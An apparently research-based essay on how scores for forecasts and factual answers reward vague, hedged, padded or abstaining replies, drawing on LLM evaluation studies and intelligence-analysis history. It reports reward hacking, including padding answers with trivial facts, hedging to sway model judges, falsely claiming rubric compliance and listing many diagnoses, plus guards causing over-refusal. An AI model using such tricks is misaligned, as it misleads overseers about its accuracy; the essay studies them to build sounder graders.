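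Suppose a grader penalizes an interval forecast by the squared distance from the outcome (0 or 1) to the nearest point of the interval, plus m times the interval's width. With m = 0, the interval from 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score. With m = 0.2, a forecaster who believes exactly 0.6 does best to state about 0.25 to 0.83, even though their belief is a single number. A second forecaster has evidence that supports anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and judges each report by its worst expected score over that range. The worst case is 0.6, so this forecaster's best report is also about 0.25 to 0.83. At m = 0.5, both should state exactly 0.6. The width of the best report therefore depends on m, and a grader can't tell from it which forecaster has the vaguer evidence.

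Dragonevskiy conjectures that two opposing pressures could bring a model's intervals to the right width. A proper score would push the model to narrow them, and bettors who profit from unfounded precision would push it to widen them. He hasn't tested this, and both pressures depend on a set of questions with known answers.

### Coverage, risk and the price of abstaining

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as a system goes from answering only the questions it is surest of to answering all of them. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) applies the sensible rule that low coverage isn't a failure in itself and should be judged only alongside risk. Risk should also be judged alongside coverage, since a system can reduce its risk just by answering fewer questions.

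Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, check which answers a model withholds. They let the model abstain, then make it guess, and compare the guesses with the correct answers. This gives two more measures: the share of wrong answers the model withheld and the share of right answers it gave. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini on questions about little-known facts.

| Method | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
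|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on the model's stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The I-CALM prompt asks the model for its confidence, announces rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and adds principles about honesty. The plain instruction gave the lowest risk, but it also led the model to withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. The same instruction reduced coverage to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B. The sum of the last two columns gives a fairer comparison. It would be 100% for random abstention, and it is 135% for the plain instruction, 148% for the confidence threshold and 145% for I-CALM. Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of the prompt's components.

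A coverage requirement prevents a system from answering only a few easy questions. If the grader in the first example required 90% coverage, the system could skip only 10 of the checks it predicted it would fail, and its pass rate would be 67% instead of 86%. But a fixed quota doesn't adjust to how many questions the system can answer correctly. A system that can answer only half of them must guess on many of the rest, and one that can answer nearly all of them can still skip the questions where it would make its worst mistakes.

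A price per abstention adapts better. If abstaining costs d, the system should answer when

$$s > \frac{c-d}{1+c}.$$

With c = 3, the threshold is 0.75 if abstaining carries no penalty, 0.5 if the penalty is 1, and zero if the penalty is the same as for a failure. The number of abstentions can then vary with the system's knowledge, and the grader can set the penalty for abstaining according to how much trouble a missing answer causes.

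On accuracy tests, a penalty seems better than a quota of answers, with the risk–coverage curve as a check on both. On consistency tests, neither makes answers more informative. A system that must give probabilities can meet any quota by answering 0.5 or copying the coin-flip forecaster, and one that must say yes or no can follow an arbitrary rule. Either system is then almost certain to agree with itself, so it will answer every question whatever the penalty. A risk–coverage curve that counted contradictions instead of errors would show zero risk at full coverage.

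## Vague free-form answers that leave nothing to contradict

A system that answers in free-form prose can reply to every question, and so never be marked as abstaining, without saying anything that its other replies could contradict. The grader also has no probabilities to compare. To tell how much the system has committed to, the grader needs a way to measure the content of a sentence.

### Measuring what a sentence rules out

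Two philosophers supplied the standard measure. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, define the content of a statement as the possibilities it rules out. Their running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. If p(s) is the prior probability of a statement s, meaning its probability before anyone looks, they measure its content and its information as

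$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s), \qquad \text{inf}(s) = -\log_2 p(s).$$

The second measure is in bits, and a statement gains one bit each time it halves the remaining probability. The table treats all 64 results as equally likely.

| Statement | Results ruled out | Information | Statements it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is a young man and b is a young woman | 60 | 4 bits | about 10¹⁸ |
| a is a woman | 32 | 1 bit | about 4 billion |
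| It is not the case that a is an old woman, b an old man and c a young man | 1 | 0.02 bits | 1 |

Two statements conflict when no result makes both of them true. A statement therefore conflicts with every statement that is true only in results it rules out. If it rules out n results, it conflicts with 2ⁿ − 1 statements, counting statements with the same meaning once and leaving out self-contradictions. The statement in the bottom row conflicts only with its own negation. Weakening a statement can only remove conflicts, because anything that contradicts the weaker version also contradicts the stronger one.

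A statement can be informative without being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false, yet it is more informative than the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200 people". A self-contradiction rules out every possibility and so carries infinite information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this, calling such a sentence "too informative to be true". A designer who rewarded informative answers and penalised only contradictions would get the verbal equivalent of the dogmatist, who tells one detailed and consistent story whether or not it is true.

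### One question, four styles of answer

Suppose a grader asks in January, "Will a strike close the port this year?" To check negation, the grader also asks whether the port will get through the year without a strike closing it. To check paraphrase, the grader asks whether dockers will shut the harbour by walking out before next January. The system agrees with whatever the question suggests, and its estimate of the date moves by three weeks when the wording changes. The table shows its replies in four styles.

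| Style | Original question | Negated question | Reworded question | Negation check | Paraphrase check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes, first on 12 June | Yes, it will stay open all year | Yes, first on 3 July | fails | fails |
| Coarse | Yes, first in the summer | Yes, it will stay open all year | Yes, first in the summer | fails | passes |
| "It depends" | It depends on the talks | It depends on the talks | It depends on the talks | passes | passes |
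| Undated | A strike will close it sooner or later | It will cope for some time yet | A walkout will shut it eventually | passes | passes |

To measure the information in the first reply of each style, suppose a reader starts with even odds on a closure this year and considers every day equally likely to be the closure's first day. The specific reply has a prior probability of 0.5/365 and carries 9.5 bits. The coarse one covers 92 days and carries 3.0 bits. If the reader is already 98% sure that a strike will someday close the port, the undated forecast carries 0.03 bits. "It depends on the talks" gives the reader no information about whether the port will close.

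Researchers often use a natural language inference model to look for contradictions between texts. The model classifies whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If a system answers "It depends on the talks" twice, the answers are identical, so the model finds no contradiction. It should also find none between "sooner or later" and "for some time yet", which are compatible. A checker that counts only contradictions passes both pairs of answers, although the system's faults haven't changed.

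A stricter negation check could require the replies to a question and its negation to contradict each other, as a yes and a no would. This would catch both vague styles, but it would also fail honest expressions of uncertainty. The paraphrase check can't be made stricter in the same way because it requires replies to agree, and a vague reply repeated word for word meets that requirement.

### What makes an answer hard to contradict

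People use "vague" for several different faults, which need different remedies. Strictly speaking, a statement is vague if it has borderline cases. A forecaster who predicts "serious disruption" at a port without saying how serious can decide afterwards whether a two-day slowdown counts. Words such as "likely" are vague in the same way. An ambiguous statement has two or more definite meanings. A forecast that the port will close to "ferries and tankers over 200 metres" is ambiguous because the limit could apply to both or only to tankers. If the port still admits short ferries, the forecaster can choose the reading that came true.

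An underspecified statement omits something it needs, such as a date. Sometimes the question has the same gap. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examines how models handle questions that don't make clear who or what they refer to. The models attempted 471 answers, and only 27 of those (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The attempted answers were wrong 52% of the time. A model that picks one referent without saying so may pick another when the wording changes. The resulting contradiction would come from the ambiguous question rather than from inconsistent beliefs.

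Coarse answers differ from vague ones because their meaning is clear. "The first closure will be in the summer" will turn out true or false, and it is the right answer for someone whose evidence points to a season but no particular day. It is a hedge only if the speaker could have given a narrower answer.

Padding consists of true statements that don't bear on the question. If the question is about a strike at a port, "The port opened in 1893 and has eleven cranes" carries many bits on Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information, but none of them help answer it. A grader who wants to reward content must therefore count only the possibilities that the question asks about. This is harder than counting facts, and several popular metrics have failed at it.

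### Factual scores that reward saying little

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it doesn't assert anything false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by this standard, so the test also scores informativeness. For example, the rating instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) count "I don't know" and off-topic remarks as uninformative, and "7 years of bad luck" as an informative but false answer to a question about smashing a mirror.

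*Listen to the Layers* (2026) multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, and describes the product as the percentage that are both. That is correct only if the two qualities are statistically independent. Suppose a model answers half the questions with informative falsehoods and says "No comment" to the rest. It is 50% truthful and 50% informative, so the product is 25%, but checking each answer for both qualities would give 0%.

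Graders commonly check longer texts by splitting them into single claims, looking each one up and reporting factual precision, the share of claims that the sources support. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can easily inflate this number. They trained models to write biographies full of trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person, or of the same easy facts reworded. On FActScore, a widely used precision metric, ordinary biographies by the small model Mistral-7B scored 54.0%, the trivial ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivial facts.

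In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies written by a model and changed about half of the supported claims into false ones. Adding enough trivial or repetitive sentences made these corrupted biographies score higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, uses Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure. It selects a set of claims in which none implies another, and weights each claim by −log of its probability given a list of truisms about the subject ("this person exists", "this person is famous"). A claim that follows from the truisms gets almost no weight. With Core, the scores of Mistral's trivial biographies fell to 36.2% and those of its repetitive ones to 21.9%, while its ordinary ones lost only about four points, to 49.6%. The scores of GPT-2's trivial biographies fell to 0.7%.

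The same weighting can penalize answers that cover every possibility. Ordinary precision would give half marks to a text that claims a coin will land heads and also that it will land tails, since one of the claims has to be true. If the list of claims also includes the combined claim that the coin lands both heads and tails, Core selects it because, by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's odd result about contradictions, an impossible claim has more information than its two parts together. The combined claim is false, so the score is zero.

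Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core doesn't remove all the ways to raise the score. It still counts a specific but irrelevant fact as informative, unless the grader adds a separate test of relevance.

### Padding under training

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards for long factual answers. They measured precision, counted supported claims, and recorded how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

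| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model trained with a reward for precision and detail scored best on the first two measures, but its answers were the least popular. It had raised both scores by adding general facts with little bearing on the question, a kind of hedge that earned more reward because detail was rewarded. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

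The relevance term gave a bonus when a judge preferred the new answer to one from the original model. It restored the preference rate with little loss of precision. But when Chen and colleagues also weighted detail heavily, the rate fell back to 45.7%.

Part of the incentive to pad comes from the precision formula. To avoid dividing by zero, the reward is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. A single true claim scores 1/2 and fifty true claims score 50/51, so a longer answer gets a higher reward even when every claim in both answers is correct.

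Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later compared this method with four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, training the same model with each. About two fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims, whichever method was used. Removing claims that a model judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general factual requests. These reductions are upper limits, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals they could assess.

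The method with the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, had taught the model to answer in a single sentence. The resulting answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. A model can raise its precision by saying almost nothing or by adding safe facts, and a penalty for short answers discourages only the first.

Amatya and colleagues gave Chen and colleagues' method only a tenth of its original training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of how well the method can work. The comparison does show that the method's reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

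### Model graders and rubrics

Language models now do much of this grading, and they grade vague replies inconsistently. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had a model grade each reply to a set of short factual questions ten times, then examined the replies whose grades varied most. Soft refusals were a recurring type. Asked how many years the character Burt had worked in his department in the television series *Severance* (the expected answer was seven), a model replied that the show gives no exact number but makes clear he has been there "for a very long time". The grades varied on whether this reply counted as an attempt to answer.

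Clear grading rules don't always stop vague answers from avoiding a wrong mark. For a question whose answer is about 120,000, the grading prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts "100k" as wrong, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted, because they neither confirm nor contradict the right figure. A model that is unsure of a number can therefore turn an error into an abstention by adding the word "around".

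Hedging words can also raise a score directly. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers to questions about images without changing the underlying claims. They changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Average scores from three model judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points, from between 2.1 and 2.4. The experiment can't separate the effect of the hedges from that of the openings.

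In a larger set of answers graded by models, Liang and colleagues found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. After training on those preferences, a model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. Nobody had asked it to hedge, so this is plausibly strategic hedging, although some of the new hedges may reflect real uncertainty.

Graders don't always favour hedges. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes two Llama models marking job interviews. Asked about feedback, one candidate said "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow." One of the models gave this answer a 1, among the lowest marks, and cited a lack of detail. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task. In both cases the wording affected the score more than it should have, so a designer can't rely on a model judge to penalise hedging without testing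 it first.

A model trained to satisfy a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet, can learn to score well with answers that are worse overall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics as the reward. On the medical questions, frontier models using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

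The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or unwanted content. If a rubric awards points for naming the right diagnosis, an answer that lists ten possible diagnoses will earn them almost every time and lose little for the nine wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test such lists separately and describe their evidence on the cause as correlational.

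Graders also made mistakes that favor vague answers. In 21.1% of the cases where the training grader gave credit that three stronger models all rejected, the answer matched only the general topic of the criterion. In another 17.9%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made. A stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, with a similar mix of types.

One defence is to require the grader to quote the text that justifies each point. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model had learned to claim that its answers met the rubric even when the requested explanation was missing. After the prompt was revised to make the grader ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Requiring quotes helps the grader detect missing content, but it can easily find something to quote in an answer that mentions every possibility.

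### Dates, criteria and forced choices

The simplest remedy for an undated forecast is to require a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. "A strike will halt all container traffic for at least 24 hours by 31 December, according to the port authority" leaves little room for argument. The grader has to set these terms, because a forecaster could choose ones that are sure to be met. A forecast of a strike "by 2100", for example, carries almost no information. The forecaster could also attach an unlikely condition, such as "if the government privatises the port", and the forecast would lapse if the condition wasn't met.

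Once it does, the forecaster can only choose a probability, and hedges by answering near 0.5. This is still an improvement on a vague answer, because a grader can measure how far forecasts shrink toward 0.5 and can score them once the outcome is known.

A grader can also make a vague answer specific enough to check by asking follow-up questions. If a forecaster predicts a closure without giving a date, the grader can ask whether the first closure will come before July, then whether it will come before April, and so on. Each yes or no supplies at most one bit. Nine questions can single out a day of the year, because they allow 2⁹, or 512, different sets of replies. The grader can then run the usual checks on the replies.

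A system with no view about the port can pass these follow-ups too, by following any fixed rule that always produces the same date. They therefore test whether the system can hold a position, and a respondent who has none must invent one or fail.

Forcing a system to choose between answering and refusing can make it refuse too often. In *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, one system mostly hedged when the reports didn't contain the answer. It said the evidence was missing, then gave a nearby figure, for example from another year, which a reader could easily mistake for the one they wanted. A guard turned some of these hedges into plain refusals, but it also made the system refuse some questions whose answers were in the reports.

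### Credit for coarse answers

Instead of forbidding coarse answers, a grader can pay less for them. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) gives each question a list of correct answers, from the most specific to the least. An answer that first matches the list at level i earns

$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)},$$

where λ sets how fast the credit falls. An answer that matches nothing earns zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the first closure will be on 12 June, 60% that it will be in the summer and 90% that it will be this year. If λ is 0.69, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25 when correct, so their expected credits are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.23. "This summer" is the best answer, which seems right. But with the same evidence, the best answer is "this year" at λ = 0.2 and "12 June" at λ = 3. The designer therefore controls how specific the answers will be by choosing λ, as with the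 weight on a decisiveness penalty.

A forecaster could also try to earn credit at two levels of precision by writing "12 June, or at any rate this summer". The matching rule discourages this because it compares the answer's words with those on the list, and extra words reduce the overlap. How well it does so depends on how much overlap is required for a match. Grading also requires the correct answers, so this method can't replace outcome labels.

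### Judging an answer by what a reader can forecast from it

All these remedies involve inspecting the text itself, whereas *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) evaluates text by its effect on a reader. The reader, a person or a model, reads the text and states probabilities for the answers to related questions. In one example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a language model and forecasts the diagnosis. The text is linguistically calibrated if it enables the reader to make calibrated forecasts.

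A calibration check alone would not catch vague text. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the 100 bills in the earlier example except what the text tells them. If the text about every bill is "it depends on the vote", the reader can only match the constant forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated. If the text conveys which bills the government backs, the reader can match the informed forecaster. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* bases its training objective on proper scoring rules because they distinguish between forecasters like these two.

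Scoring answers by how much they help a reader make forecasts handles most of the faults described above without a separate rule for each. An undated forecast doesn't help a reader who must give a probability for this year, and neither does an irrelevant fact about cranes. A coarse answer gets credit for whatever help it gives, and an honest hedge can get some too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a reader who noticed the hedges could forecast errors slightly better.

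Scoring a text by how well a reader can forecast from it introduces new weaknesses. A reader who already knows the answer will forecast well whatever the text says, so the grader should subtract the score the reader gets without the text. If the reader is a model and takes part in the training, the writer may learn phrases that change that reader's forecasts but mean little to people. Testing the finished text on other readers would expose this. The score also covers only the questions the grader asks, so a system that can predict them isn't rewarded for being clear about anything else.

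The method also requires knowing the outcomes. A grader who doesn't know which bills passed can measure how far the text shifted the reader's predictions, but not whether it shifted them in the right direction. Rewarding the size of the shift would favour certainty, like any other reward for decisiveness.

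## Vague estimates in intelligence analysis and punditry

Intelligence analysts and political commentators were making forecasts too vague to contradict long before chatbots were. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes the best-known case. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates, where Kent was a senior official, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

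Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had approved the same sentence with different forecasts in mind, and a check that compared their written statements would still have found them consistent. No attack came in 1951, so the forecast's Brier score would be 0.04 if it meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

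### Kent's scale and its opponents

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first listed 11 expressions and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. They then started with the odds, chose words to match, and settled on five terms, from "almost certainly not" to "almost certain".

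They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst couldn't estimate, and they banned putting adjectives in front of it. An analyst who wrote "possible" would be openly declining to give odds, whereas "serious possibility" hinted at odds without giving any. Analysts needed such a word because policymakers wouldn't accept a plain refusal. According to Kent, officials who were told that something was impossible to estimate asked what the analysts were paid for, or threatened to take the question to people who knew less. The analysts then often replied with a string of "ifs" and no estimate of how likely any of them was.

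Some colleagues laughed at the scale and others never bothered to learn it. Kent's most serious opponents, whom he called "poets", thought writing about politics could convey only a general impression, and one of them accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent admitted they had one strong argument, which was that many readers were poets too and would miss a carefully chosen term. He gave up on printing the scale in every estimate.

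He also thought that vague wording protected the analysts who used it. They looked, "consciously or subconsciously", for expressions that seemed to mean something definite but freed them from responsibility for it. "Reportedly" and "suggests" served this purpose, as did "serious possibility". On this account, the hedging was strategic even when the analysts weren't aware of it.

The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, is much closer to Kent's view than to the poets'. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued it as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The table lists the directive's terms beside Kent's.

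| Directive 203 term | Range | Kent's nearest term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | none | |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | none | |
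| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

Under the directive, analysts should also address the timing and nature of an event, and should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. But an analyst with good evidence can still hedge by writing "roughly even chance".

Analysts don't always use the scale, either. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election came with a list of 14 probability terms, but its key judgements used "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead, which describe how well supported the analysts think a judgement is. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates that only a "tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited followed the directive's framework.

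### Forecasts that are right whatever happens

The psychologist Philip Tetlock makes the same complaint about pundits in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (2015). He reports that readers may take "distinct possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. A pundit who uses the phrase can therefore claim to have given a clear warning if the event happens, or to have only called it possible if it doesn't.

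If a pundit could claim to have meant 80% whenever the event happened and 20% whenever it didn't, they would have a Brier score of 0.04 on every question. Someone who honestly says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16.

Vague forecasts often sound decisive. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says that prominent pundits describe a vivid scenario and then attach a vague qualifier, without giving conditions, a date or a probability, so they only appear to risk being wrong. He thinks this is a rational way to stay credible in an unpredictable world. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he added that the media seek out people who project confidence and tell a powerful story. A grader who rewarded a decisive tone would therefore reward these pundits too.

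For the research behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had experts commit to numerical forecasts. In the usual format, according to Collins's notes on the book, an expert divided ten points among three defined outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years and collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book that Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered sure things did not. These errors show overconfidence, which vague language can hide as easily as it can hide excessive caution.

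The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock co-led, took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Because the question had a deadline and required a number, forecasters couldn't answer with "sooner or later" or "could". They could still answer 50%, but they knew their answers would be graded with a Brier score.

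Tetlock also proposed scoring pundits who wouldn't give numbers. A politically balanced panel of readers would infer the probability each pundit meant, and the pundit could correct it. When the economist Larry Summers wrote that risks "tilt heavily" toward inflation below official targets, the panel read this as 70–99% and took 85% as its estimate. The tournament's best forecasters said 72%.

When readers infer probabilities from a vague report, they may supply their own views. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), analysts read intelligence reports and inferred probabilities from them. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these probabilities correlated strongly with the readers' personal forecasts. It's therefore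 unclear how much of each number came from the report.

### What numerical precision is worth

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used the Good Judgment Project's records to estimate how much accuracy forecasters lose by using words instead of numbers. The records included 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions. They divided the probability scale into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores.

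With two bands, for example, every forecast above 50% became 75%. The two bands represent reports that say only "we assess" or "we judge", which implies that something is probably true. Three bands represent low, moderate and high confidence. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average across the questions. Superforecasters are those who finished in the top 2% each year.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Directive 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
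|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Coarse scales hurt the best forecasters most, because they had the most information to lose. The median loss for superforecasters was 142% with two bands and 1.7% with the Directive 203 bands. The large percentage losses partly reflect how small their original scores were. If a superforecaster says 95% and the event happens, rounding to 75% worsens the score from 0.0025 to 0.0625, which is 25 times as bad but a difference of only 0.06.

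The loss from the Directive 203 bands is small for most people. Where the bands are placed also seems to matter, since superforecasters' losses differ greatly between the directive's seven bands and seven equal ones. The directive has narrow bands at both ends of the scale, where superforecasters' distinctions were most useful.

These figures probably understate the harm vague language does in practice. The calculation assumes that the writer picks the right term and that the reader knows exactly which band it stands for. Neither assumption held for "serious possibility". Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody in their data forecast in words, so the study compares numbers with rounded numbers. The forecasts were short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed, so they provide little evidence of how useful precision is for events several years away.

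### The case for words

Defenders of verbal estimates worry most about false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman and colleagues answer that such small differences did carry information. For superforecasters, the smallest number of bands that caused no statistically detectable loss averaged 11.3, close to the 11 terms that Kent had thought too many.

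Some of their results also support the other side. When they did the same calculation for each question separately, the average was only 6.1 bands, and seven or fewer were enough on 58% of questions. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts to the midpoints of seven equal bands slightly improved the median score, presumably because many of those forecasts were overconfident.

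The objection about numeracy looks weaker. After allowing for general forecasting skill, Friedman and colleagues found that education, numeracy and thinking style did not predict who could make fine distinctions, but an hour of training in probability did. The analysts Kent called poets could therefore probably have learned to use numbers.

Warnings about false precision may apply more to the people writing estimates than to those reading them. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided numerical ratings because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". Critics also worry that readers take numbers too seriously. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested such claims in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions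 and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what the critics feared. But people who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

Estimates can also be unstable. Many scholars of international relations think that small events can have very large political effects, so a figure of 62% may be out of date within a week. That seems a good reason to date a forecast, give a range or revise it often, but not to write "serious possibility", because readers can't tell from that phrase when the analyst's estimate has moved from 30% to 60%.

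Vague wording can badly mislead readers, even when the writer isn't trying to hide anything. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable.

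The former analyst in The Cipher Brief proposes four broad bands, arguing that people would actually use them and be more willing to commit to a judgment. This could be an improvement if analysts really do ignore the seven-band scale, though the rounding results suggest that four bands would discard information from the best analysts' estimates.

The best evidence in favour of verbal probabilities comes from intelligence reports. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts and were able to translate the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them into numbers. Those 2,013 forecasts were very well calibrated and separated likely events from unlikely ones well. They were also underconfident, as analysts tended to give less extreme probabilities than their record justified. Part of that may come from the translation, since an analyst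 who wrote "likely" may have meant a higher number than Mandel and Barnes assigned.

The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, were too imprecise to translate into probabilities. When Mandel and Barnes gave them all a probability of 0.5, the full set still did much better than guesswork. But this doesn't show that the vague forecasts contained anything useful, because an analyst could have written 0.5 without any evidence.

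### How people and language models read probability words

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials on the odds they attached to common phrases. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Of the 41 phrases, 16 met this standard. "Probably" was one of them, with 90% of the analysts giving odds close to 75%. "Serious possibility" failed because only 49% of the analysts were close to the most common answer, and their answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. Policy officials generally assigned the phrases lower odds than the analysts did.

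Readers also interpret probability words differently depending on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports studies in which the same word suggested a higher probability when the event was common and, among equally common events, when the consequences were worse. A reader may therefore take "likely" to mean one number in a forecast of war and another in a forecast of a trade deal. Printing a probability range beside each word should help, but only if readers look at it.

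Language models interpret expressions of probability in roughly the same way as people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 such expressions into numbers, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

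That difference could decide whether a noncommittal answer passes a coherence check. Suppose a system calls both an event and its negation "possible", and the grader converts the words into numbers before testing whether the numbers add up to 1.

| Words for the event and its negation | Total using people's averages | Total using models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible" and "possible" | 0.74 | 1.02 |
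| "Likely" and "unlikely" | 0.85 | 0.96 |

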